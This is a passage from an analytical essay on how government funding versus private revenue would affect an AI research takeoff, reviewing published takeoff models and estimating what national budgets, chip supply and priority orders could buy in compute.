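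The response could also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A more capable AI might alarm legislators into cutting the project's budget, which would make the response negative and the total smaller than the software loop alone. In an emergency, legislators might respond more strongly than investors would, which would put the response above 1.

Legislators may also raise the budget for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI is, such as a rival country's military spending. In the model, such an increase is an outside input that speeds up progress but does not make the acceleration self-sustaining. The same is true in Burtsev's model, because extra spending there speeds up both the gains from better AI and the rate at which the easy discoveries run out.

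Outside growth has a larger effect when the loops are stronger, even if they add up to less than one. In the same equations, the loops multiply its direct effect on capability growth by 1/(1 − total) in the long run. This multiplier is 2.5 when the total is 0.6 and 6.7 when it is 0.85. A weak budget response can therefore slow progress considerably even when neither funding system would reach the threshold. But a government that increased spending fast enough for its own reasons could still produce a rapid takeoff.

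### When several kinds of research feed one another

The calculation so far is simple because y multiplies everything in the training and experiment loops and does not affect the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model with several research sectors. Research in one sector can make research in another more productive, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

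In this model, as Ord explains, the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Once AI can do all software research, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, but ideas also become harder to find. If the return to research is one, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the two effects cancel exactly and each doubling takes as long as the last. Full automation of software research would then put the software loop at the threshold.

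That calculation omits the fact that experiments also need compute, which means more AI labour alone may not double the pace of discovery. But it also omits the possibility that AI researchers become more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, which would strengthen the loop.

When software is close to the threshold, a small contribution from other sectors can push growth past it. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation in which AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth heads toward infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

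Removing the economic loop from a growth model and leaving everything else unchanged would give the wrong estimate of the effect of public funding. These models store the links between inputs in a matrix. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the rows are algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, experiment compute and compute for AI researchers. Each row shows how strongly growth in that input responds to the level of every input. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the inputs amplify one another, is greater than one.

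When an appropriation replaces revenue, the entries in the four rows for compute and data change. The row for algorithmic efficiency stays the same, so any compute the government buys still speeds up research. A government may respond differently to each need, perhaps buying chips for experiments more readily than data. If so, each of the four rows needs its own budget response, and scaling the whole revenue loop by one number no longer works.

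Some links remain without sales. If engineers can use the AI to design better chips, hardware research speeds up even when the AI developer earns nothing from it. Other links may disappear without customers. AI-driven economic activity generates data that developers can use for training, and a project without customers would have to find a substitute.

Tax revenue can also create an economic loop. If a government spends a fixed share of GDP on AI, its AI budget rises when AI makes the economy grow. But businesses have to use the AI for this to happen, so the loop would be weak if the project did not release its best models.

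### How long each loop takes

The threshold shows whether progress accelerates, but a loop that takes years to complete cannot accelerate it very quickly. Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show the importance of a loop's generation time, the time it takes to go around once. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total.

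Now suppose that a doubling can never take less than three months. The researchers reach that limit on the fourth doubling, and from then on computers become 16 times faster each year. Growth is extremely rapid but no longer accelerates. Growth also cannot approach infinity in a finite time if the time per trip around the loop shrinks too slowly, however much AI improves on each trip. For example, if successive trips take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

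According to Ord, generation times can range from seconds for redesigning the software tools around a model, to months for improving pretraining, to decades for developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. The quickest loops improve only a small part of an AI system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon unless other parts improve too.

One trip around the revenue loop takes roughly one to two years when suppliers have to build new capacity. A trip around the software loop can take as little as a few months. In Burtsev's equations, if a discovery puts AI slightly ahead of its expected path, the lead can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where R is the loop's strength and τ is the time one trip takes.

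At this maximum rate, a software loop of 1.1 that goes around every three months would double the lead in a little under two years. In the illustrative case with private funding, a software loop of 0.6 takes three months and money loops totaling 0.5 take 18 months. The total is again 1.1, but extending Burtsev's formula to loops of different lengths gives a doubling time of about six years. If appropriating money added another year to the money loops, the doubling time would be about nine years, even with a budget response of 1.

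In the funding example, private funding raises the total from 0.6 to 1.1, which makes the acceleration self-sustaining, but the money loops are slow, so the acceleration would build up over many years. In a takeoff that lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, the revenue loop completes about one cycle. Most of the chips that arrive during those months would come from orders developers placed before the takeoff or soon after it began. Switching from private to public funding partway through would therefore have little effect on compute at first, unless the switch disrupted those orders.

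Ord also warns against relying too heavily on the measured strength of a loop. A total above one over some period is evidence that growth could become explosive, but not proof, because the elasticities and the generation time may change later. And a takeoff doesn't need to be explosive to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

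### When the source of the money matters

The source of funding matters most when better algorithms cannot sustain progress by themselves. This happens if the strength of the software loop is well below one, and could also happen if algorithmic progress depends on having more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic efficiency for pretraining has grown about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Some algorithms may be useful only to developers who can afford enormous training runs.

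Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 100 units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms.

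If real AI development resembles this, the estimate of 0.6 for the software loop is too high for a project with a fixed budget. Researchers measured algorithmic progress while training compute was growing several-fold a year, and some of that progress may have depended on that growth. If compute stopped growing, the software loop could weaken too, and a fixed budget would then slow progress more than the worked example suggests.

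Gundlach's results may, however, reflect what developers chose to work on rather than a limit on what is possible. Developers have expanded their computing power rapidly, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with small training runs. A project with limited compute would have a strong reason to look for them, as university researchers already do.

Compute could also become more important as a takeoff progresses. AI is likely to improve some parts of model development sooner than others, particularly those where changes are easy to check, and the gains from these parts may run out. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on chips currently uses 50 percent of their capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. The software loop might then exceed one for a while before falling back below one, leaving the developer dependent on new chips again.

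The effect of a budget also depends on what it buys. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. This suggests that spending more on AI agents adds little once they have found the easy improvements, at least on a narrow task like this one. Spending on larger experiments and training runs may do more.

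Funding matters much less if the software loop is well above one and researchers can keep improving algorithms with the compute they already have. Each trip around the loop would then take months, and even a fixed budget would allow a self-sustaining acceleration. The amount of compute a project has when the acceleration begins would matter more than how its budget responds afterwards. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop AI research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, although Anthropic's compute is still growing fast.

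## What published takeoff models assume about spending

The best-known takeoff models handle compute growth in different ways. In Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, spending rises on a schedule. In *GATE* (2025), which Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest. The AI Futures Project takes the growth of compute as given. None of these models includes a legislature, so anyone who applies their forecasts to a government project has to change the spending assumptions.

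### Davidson's spending schedule

Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the effective compute used in the largest training run would have to grow about 10,000-fold over that period. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so it grows when algorithms improve, when a dollar buys more computing power, or when the run's budget increases.

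Davidson assumed that companies and investors would increase spending faster once they "woke up" to AI's value, which happens in the model when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, and world spending on chips doubles every three years. Spending on a single run can rise to about 1 percent of world output. The money could come from AI companies' sales or from investors who had seen impressive demonstrations, but Davidson did not model either source in detail.

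Some of the evidence for this schedule comes from government programmes. To estimate how fast chip spending could grow, Davidson looked at semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the wartime expansion of munitions production. For the hardware research estimate, he drew on US defence and space research after the Second World War. The schedule therefore describes a determined government about as well as an industry.

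Industry spending has grown faster than the assumed doubling every three years. Large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, which doubles it in 16 months. Total AI spending is already close to 1 percent of world output, the limit that Davidson set for one training run.

The model also has an economic loop, in which spending on compute is a share of GDP. If AI raises GDP growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending grows 4 points faster too. This happens only if businesses use the AI. Davidson's full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years if AI automates nothing and about five years if it automates tasks as soon as it can. Most of that difference probably doesn't depend on customers, because AI also speeds up software and hardware research, and a project could use it for that without releasing it. Automating half of all research tasks would more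 than double the pace of research, a much larger effect than a few extra points of growth in spending.

A simpler calculation in the same report, which leaves out AI's help with research, shows what a consolidated project might gain by pooling chips. Of the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, a factor of ten comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. The other factor of 1,000 comes from better software, better chips and higher spending, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, so the takeoff lasts about eight years. If a government gave one project all the chips on the first day, the project would start faster but still need about eight years to gain the factor of 1,000.

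### GATE's planner

*GATE* calculates spending on compute rather than taking it as an input. It treats the world economy as if one planner ran it to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. The planner divides output between consumption and investment, and splits the investment among chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. More compute allows AI to automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

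This planner is more like a far-sighted treasury than a company, because it counts the benefits to everyone, not just the profits it can keep, and can direct any share of the world's output towards AI. Erdil and colleagues chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that, under this approach, spending on compute could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level when it was published, though it calls this an early result that needs more investigation. Today's spending is roughly a tenth of that projected level.

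Private investors are likely to be more cautious than GATE's planner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would rather expand tenfold at a time, checking the returns at each stage, than commit to a thousandfold increase. GATE has optional settings that make the planner more like them. In one, the planner doesn't know how much compute is needed for automation and learns from results, which should reduce investment. In another, the planner ignores part of the benefit that AI research brings to the rest of society.

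Even with perfect foresight, the planner invests only because AI will be useful across the economy. If a project permanently kept its models private, they would not automate work elsewhere, output would not rise and the planner would have no reason to buy chips. The planner does not aim to stay ahead of a rival country.

Erdil and colleagues also use spending to set the model's starting point. They estimate the share of tasks AI already automates by finding the share that would make current spending on compute worthwhile. If a government were buying most of the chips for military reasons, this method would overestimate how useful AI already was to businesses.

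Other parts of GATE apply no matter who pays. A chip factory takes around two years to build, so a sudden rush of orders raises prices. Let n be the amount of compute that buyers add in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. In GATE, they pay the basic price multiplied by

[(1 + an)^χ − 1] / (aχn)

where a and χ determine how steeply costs rise. Erdil and colleagues consider values of χ above 2. As an illustration, take a = 1 and χ = 3. Buyers who add half the existing stock in a year pay about 1.6 times the basic price, and buyers who add twice the existing stock pay 4.3 times. A government that wanted a huge amount of compute immediately would get less for its money than one that spread its orders over several years, unless it took the place of other buyers.

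GATE also assumes that the stock of compute loses about 30 percent a year as chips fail or become obsolete. Including this loss lowers the earlier estimate of how much the world's stock would grow in a year of flat spending from 80 percent to about 50 percent. If spending stayed flat for many years, the stock would eventually grow only as fast as chips improved.

### Models that take compute growth as given

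*AI 2027* is a scenario in which a company automates its own research and develops superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), which starts from what chip suppliers could produce. *Compute Forecast* projects that chip performance will improve by 35 percent a year and production will grow by 65 percent a year, limited mainly by advanced packaging and fast memory. Together, these increases multiply the world's AI compute by about 2.25 each year. The leading company's share also rises, so its compute grows 3.4-fold a year.

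Dean then calculated what all this would cost, and the total rises by a factor of about 2.4 each year. The number of chips determines the cost, which is the reverse of the revenue loop. The revenue forecast is a separate extrapolation from OpenAI's past sales, and it reaches $45 billion for the leading company in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. No equation connects revenue to compute, though revenue did influence Dean's judgment about who would get the chips. For example, Meta's share of the world's compute falls because its AI revenue doesn't justify as much building.

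The forecast has held up well so far. Another quarter like the third would bring Anthropic's 2026 revenue to about $50 billion. Dean expected the leading company to spend $40 billion on compute that year, not far below OpenAI's planned $50 billion. Funding still matters, because a forecast based on supply works when buyers can pay for everything suppliers make. Private capital has been plentiful enough for that for the past two years.

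In the scenario, the leading company also reduces the share of its compute that serves customers from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent at the end of 2027, while the share used for research experiments rises from 4 to 35 percent. The company delays releasing its best models because they are so valuable for its own research. Revenue keeps growing because the smaller share still amounts to more than 20 times as many chips as in 2024.

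The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since built a more detailed model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, describes the latest version. Compute growth is still an input, and the group has not revised its figures for it since December 2025, though one of the three authors now expects more investment in data centres than he did then. The model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The same author thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

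The new version does include revenue, which rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the group uses revenue as a measure of progress to help estimate when AI will be able to automate coding, not to calculate how many chips a company can afford.

Connecting the two would create a strong revenue loop. Tripling training compute would add the seven points that correspond to nearly three times the revenue, so 1 percent more training compute would bring in about 1 percent more revenue. That is more than twice the 0.4 percent estimated earlier from industry-wide growth. The true figure is probably lower, because the leading company's revenue can also grow when it gives customers a larger share of its compute or raises its profit margins.

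Other models make the same assumption about compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) bases its forecast on current rates of compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) defines progress as growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. It treats progress as proportional to the growth of research compute on a logarithmic scale. A project that rented its compute on a flat budget would get only about 30 percent more each year as chips improved, compared with OpenAI's fourfold annual growth, so its progress would be about a fifth as fast. Flat funding slows progress this much because the model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

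Chip supply could eventually matter more than money. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips. A government could then expand its project quickly only by taking chips from other buyers.

### Adding a government budget

Each model would need a different change to represent a project that a government pays for.

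| Model | What determines spending or compute | Change needed for a government budget |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The date of the "wake-up", then fixed growth rates up to a limit | Use the date and size of the appropriation, and remove the link to GDP if the project keeps its models |
| *GATE* | The planner's choice between consumption now and later | Set the investment in advance, or have the planner value national security as well as consumption |
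| Dean | Chip supply and the leading company's share of it | Change the project's share of the chips |
| AI Futures Project | Compute figures that the user enters | Enter the compute that the appropriation would buy |

GATE would be fairly easy to adapt to government budgets, because the part that turns investment into compute works separately from the planner. A modeller could enter a series of annual appropriations and see how much compute they would buy. The AI Futures model is also better suited to modelling government budgets than it was before August, because it now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run. The group made this change partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available to developers.

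Predicting the appropriations is harder. Entering a fixed series sets the budget response to zero, and none of these models includes an estimate of its actual size. Without such an estimate, applying an AI Futures forecast to a government project means assuming that legislators would fund compute as quickly as the group expects private companies to buy it.

### A flat budget and doubling commercial spending

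To see how much the shape of a budget can matter, suppose a private developer starts by spending $100 billion a year on compute, roughly what a leading developer might spend in 2027, and doubles that rate every year. A government project gets $300 billion a year from the start, and its budget stays flat. The $300 billion is an illustrative figure, not an estimate of what a legislature would approve.

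After t years, the developer is spending 100 × 2^t billion dollars a year. It catches up with the project's annual spending when 2^t = 3, after about 1.6 years. By then, the project has spent about $475 billion in total and the developer about $290 billion. Their cumulative spending is equal when

100 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2 = 300t

which happens after about 2.75 years.

The table shows cumulative spending in billions of dollars, along with two other possible budgets. One starts at $300 billion a year and grows by 30 percent a year. In the other, legislators halve the budget at the start of the third year and keep it there.

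| Years | Commercial | Flat budget | Budget growing 30 percent a year | Budget halved in year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 300 | 343 | 300 |
| 2 | 433 | 600 | 789 | 600 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 900 | 1,369 | 750 |
| 4 | 2,164 | 1,200 | 2,122 | 900 |
| 5 | 4,472 | 1,500 | 3,102 | 1,050 |

With 30 percent growth, the project leads in cumulative spending for about 3.9 years. If the budget is halved, it leads for 2.5 years, only three months less than with a flat budget, because the developer is already catching up quickly when the cut comes. The cut has a larger effect later, costing the project $450 billion by the end of year five.

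The result also depends on how fast commercial spending grows. If the developer's spending grows 70 percent a year, the recent rate for large cloud companies, its cumulative spending overtakes the flat budget's after 3.6 years. If its spending triples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2026, this takes 1.7 years.

The developer catches up somewhat sooner when measured in compute, because it buys more of its chips later, when they are better. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year and the stock depreciates at GATE's rate, the developer has more compute than the project after about 2.4 years. The project's sudden start might also push up the price of its chips.

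Whether the project or the developer spends more therefore depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it began when the money arrived and lasted 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, the project, with its flat budget, would be ahead throughout and would have spent about 1.7 times as much as the developer by the end. Over the five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario, the developer would spend three times as much as the project. To match that, the project would need a flat budget of about $890 billion a year.

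Investors might not pay for five years of doubling, which would take one developer's spending to $3.2 trillion a year, more than three times what the whole industry spends now. But even if the developer's spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year, its five-year total would be about $3 trillion, twice the total under the flat budget.

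## How much compute a national budget could buy

The $300 billion budget in that example is close to the Apollo programme's peak spending, scaled to today's US economy. In July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated that this budget could fund, by the end of 2027, the kind of training run that forecasters expected from private developers in 2030. Private spending has since grown so fast that an Apollo-sized budget would buy fewer chips than American companies already buy.

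### The 2025 estimate, step by step

At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8 percent during Apollo, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed that Congress would support spending the larger amount three years in a row, and examined only what the money would buy.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
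| Hardware budget | 80 percent of $244 billion | $195 billion a year |
| Computing power bought in the first year | 22 billion operations per second for each dollar | 4.3 × 10^21 operations per second |
| Total after three years | Each dollar buys 30 percent more every year | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Lower numerical precision | Chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones | 3.4 × 10^22 |
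| Speed in practice | Training achieves 40 percent of the chips' peak speed | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

The starting price works out to about $45,000 per Nvidia H100. The resulting training run would use roughly 5,700 times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A budget equal to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would pay for a run half as large.

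Berg and Ho's headline figure is somewhat higher, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It comes from projecting Nvidia's sales to US buyers and supposing that a single project gets nearly all the chips. That would give the project computing power equal to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. (They put the resulting run at 3 × 10^29 FLOP in one place, but with the assumptions in the table it comes to 1.9 × 10^29, which fits the headline.)

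Berg and Ho then estimated how much electricity the 27 million chips would need. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, and cooling and other overheads add a tenth, so 27 million H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts (GW). Newer chips do the same work with less power, and Berg and Ho assumed that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year. They also multiplied by the 40 percent utilisation from the table and arrived at 7.4 GW, more than the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average.

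The 7.4 GW estimate is probably much too low because it adjusts power for utilisation. Utilisation measures how much arithmetic a chip does compared with its peak, and a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Without that adjustment, the estimate is about 18 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 GW, which also implies at least 18 GW for 27 million. Construction costs suggest an even higher figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that a large AI data centre typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, including the chips, so three years of Apollo-sized budgets would build around 24 GW.

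Berg and Ho thought 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation due in 2027 could power the whole project, but that would not be enough for 18 GW. Power would limit a project less if it pooled existing chips instead of buying new ones, because it would inherit data centres that already have electricity and could spread a training run across many of them. It would have to spread the run because the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

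### Pooled chips and new money

Berg and Ho estimate that a national project could bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years, with about one of those years coming from pooling existing chips. Newer data suggest a slightly smaller gain from pooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading US developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, the largest of the five. If the leading developer's compute grows fourfold a year, merging all five would bring that growth forward by about 11 months.

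The project could gain more by taking over every AI chip in the country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, close to the 75 percent that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found in a sample of large machines. That share would have been about 11.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 6.6 times OpenAI's compute, and taking it over would gain the project 16 months. But many of those chips are used to choose advertisements, recommend videos or run other companies' software, and those services would have to stop or move.

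A national project with a budget of $244 billion a year would at most roughly double US purchases of AI hardware, because Berg and Ho projected that US buyers would spend about $230 billion a year anyway. Purchases would double only if those buyers kept spending and suppliers could fill all the orders. When compute grows fourfold annually, a doubling is equal to half a year of growth. If the project replaced those buyers instead, the country would end up with about as many chips as it would have had without the project.

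Much of the remaining speed-up comes from how the project would use its chips. Berg and Ho assume it would put all of them into one training run for 100 days. Private developers can't do that, because they need chips for customers and for experiments. The project would need chips for experiments too. A giant run produces a bigger model sooner, but it doesn't increase the total compute available for research, which is what matters in most models of a takeoff.

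### The same budget in late 2026

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that rate, data centre customers pay Nvidia about $430 billion a year. If 72 percent of the chips go to the United States, as in recent years, US buyers account for about $310 billion. An Apollo-sized project would have $195 billion a year to spend on hardware from all suppliers.

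The large technology companies also pay for buildings, power equipment and other suppliers' chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Some of this is for things other than AI, and some is for data centres abroad. The four companies other than SpaceX spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, as Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX*.

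| Annual spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | 122 |
| Apollo's peak share of GDP | 244 |
| Nvidia's data centre sales to US buyers, at the latest quarterly rate | about 310 |
| Nvidia's data centre sales worldwide, at the same rate | about 430 |
| Capital spending by the five companies in 2026 | up to 828 |
| US defence | about 1,000 |

The five companies spend an Apollo-sized budget about every three and a half months. To match them, Congress would have to appropriate about 2.5 percent of GDP a year, three times Apollo's peak share. Private spending is still growing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 percent in its next financial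 year.

Companies have already bought about as many chips as Berg and Ho thought a national project might have at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did over the latest year of data, it will reach about 52 million, including some 37 million in the United States. Even if the chips sold in the last quarter were not yet installed, nearly 30 million of the US total would be running.

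Two updates to Berg and Ho's calculation almost exactly cancel out. Epoch AI now finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, not 30 percent, but chips and other computing hardware account for only about 68 percent of a data centre's cost, not 80 percent. Starting in 2027 instead of 2025 would buy more computing power, because chips are better now. Three years of Apollo-sized budgets would then pay for a run of 2.0 to 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2029. In 2024, Epoch AI expected private developers to be capable of a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. So a project that bought its own chips, without pooling anyone else's, could do a run of that size at roughly the same time as private developers.

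An Apollo-sized budget would be more than two and a half times what OpenAI and Anthropic together now pay for compute. It would no longer cover both companies' bills if they tripled in 2027, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

Those bills are mostly rent to cloud companies, which pay for construction up front and expect to sell the capacity to many customers over several years. If a government project took over the developers and left the rest of the AI market alone, the cloud companies might well keep building, and the government would need to pay only the rent. If the project also closed the market for the best models, the cloud companies would have less reason to build, and the government would have to pay for much of the construction too. In that case, a budget on the scale of past crash programmes could end up only replacing commercial money, and the country's compute might grow more slowly than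 before.

### When more money meets the same supply

Over a few months, a bigger budget mostly can't buy proportionally more chips, because factories are already making nearly all they can. The comparisons so far have assumed that it can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply of advanced processors, memory and packaging, the step that joins them.

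How much of the new money disappears into higher prices depends on the elasticity of supply, or how strongly production responds to price. If total spending grows by a factor E and the elasticity is s, then

price rises by a factor of E^(1/(1+s)), and quantity by a factor of E^(s/(1+s))

If the government added $244 billion a year to the $828 billion that the five companies spend, and the companies didn't change their budgets, total spending would rise by 29 percent.

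| Elasticity of supply | Change in price | Change in chips sold | Change in chips for existing buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +29% | none | −23% |
| 1 | +14% | +14% | −12% |
| 3 | +7% | +21% | −6% |

If the elasticity of chip supply is zero, the project can only get chips that other buyers would have used. This is probably roughly true for the first few months, and the jump in chip rental prices in early 2026 is consistent with it.

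Manufacturers can increase supply much more when buyers order in advance. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This rise suggests that manufacturers are preparing for much higher output. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it shipped for Google between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly by switching to a more powerful model. Such an increase takes a long time to plan, which gives a government another reason to announce its purchases early.

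A consolidated project would also have bargaining power that today's buyers lack. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If the government bought most of its chips and negotiated that down to 50 cents, each chip would cost half as much. The savings could pay for factories or power plants, but chip output wouldn't immediately double. Lower profits might also discourage Nvidia and its rivals from expanding.

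In China, the supply of chips limits how much computing power the government can buy, so a bigger budget would not add much in the short run. US export controls restrict what Chinese buyers can import, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028.

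Specialists are scarce too. The best-known evidence on how public money affects their pay is Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which used US survey data on the wages of scientific workers. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of qualified scientists changes slowly, so when the government spends more on research, a significant part of the money raises the pay of people who were already doing the work. The effect was strongest in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the paper, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get similar raises.

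Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, so a programme that seemed to buy $130–150 million of research may have bought only $100 million. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so public spending reduced private research.

This applies only partly to AI, because compute costs more than salaries. If salaries are a third of research costs, as in the earlier estimate of the experiment loop, the same effect on pay would reduce the research that new money buys by about a tenth. That reduction would shrink further as AI took over the researchers' work. A merger would also leave fewer employers bidding for researchers, which might hold down their pay or persuade some to leave. The mechanism also applies to chips, though. When chip production can't rise, the extra money goes mostly to Nvidia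 and its suppliers.

Other research finds that public funding attracts private money. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites a study in which each extra dollar of publicly funded research led companies to spend another 27 cents on their own research. Companies spend more because they can build on discoveries from public research. A secret project would share few discoveries, so I expect Goolsbee's result to be the better guide.

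A government can avoid some of these price rises by paying for more supply instead of only adding to demand. Romer (2001) considered the same choice in the market for scientists and engineers in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*. For compute, subsidizing supply would mean paying for packaging lines, memory factories and power stations before ordering the chips that need them. The money would then take longer to produce any compute.

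### Getting chips without outbidding anyone

The US government can also get scarce goods through the Defense Production Act, which lets it issue priority orders that suppliers must fill before other customers' orders. Suppliers may not charge more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one. The US-China Commission recommended the DX rating, the highest priority available, for AI.

Such orders are not unusual. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and that the Manhattan Project had a similar power, called the AAA rating.

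A priority order would give the project first claim on chips without increasing the supply. If the project spent its whole $195 billion hardware budget at Nvidia, it would take about 45 percent of the company's data centre sales worldwide, or 63 percent of the US share. Other buyers would compete for the remaining chips and probably push up the price. The project would therefore save money, but cloud companies and their customers would bear much of the cost. Any private developers still operating outside the project would also have less compute.

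The act has less force abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the memory in them. The US government can tell Nvidia which customers to serve first, but it can't use the act to order a Taiwanese factory to put Nvidia's chips ahead of Apple's. A war over Taiwan is one of the more likely reasons for starting a national project, and Berg and Ho point out that such a war would also threaten the supply of chips.

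Priority orders may do more for electricity, because more of the equipment and all of the power stations are in the United States. The most recent US power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. Berg and Ho suggest giving priority to the project's orders for generating equipment, or requisitioning power from existing plants near large data centres in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania. Bringing either site up to 7.4 GW would take less than 3 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. Reaching 18 GW at one site would take about 9 or 28 percent, enough for residents to notice.

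### How far a government could go

In wartime, governments have spent a far larger share of GDP than Apollo took. The blog post *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts US spending on the First World War at 12.3 percent of GDP in 1918, and on the Second World War at 37.8 percent in 1944. These figures cover the whole war effort, whereas Apollo was a single project. In today's economy, 12.3 percent would be about $4 trillion a year, more than nine times what data centre customers now pay Nvidia. A government that budgeted that much for AI would buy all the available chips long before it had spent the money.

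Except in wartime, the budget matters more. If Congress borrowed enough to match the five companies' 2026 spending for three years, it would add about $2.5 trillion to the national debt. At an illustrative rate of 4 percent, interest would cost $100 billion a year, almost as much as a new Manhattan Project. Most of the chips would be obsolete well before the government repaid the debt.

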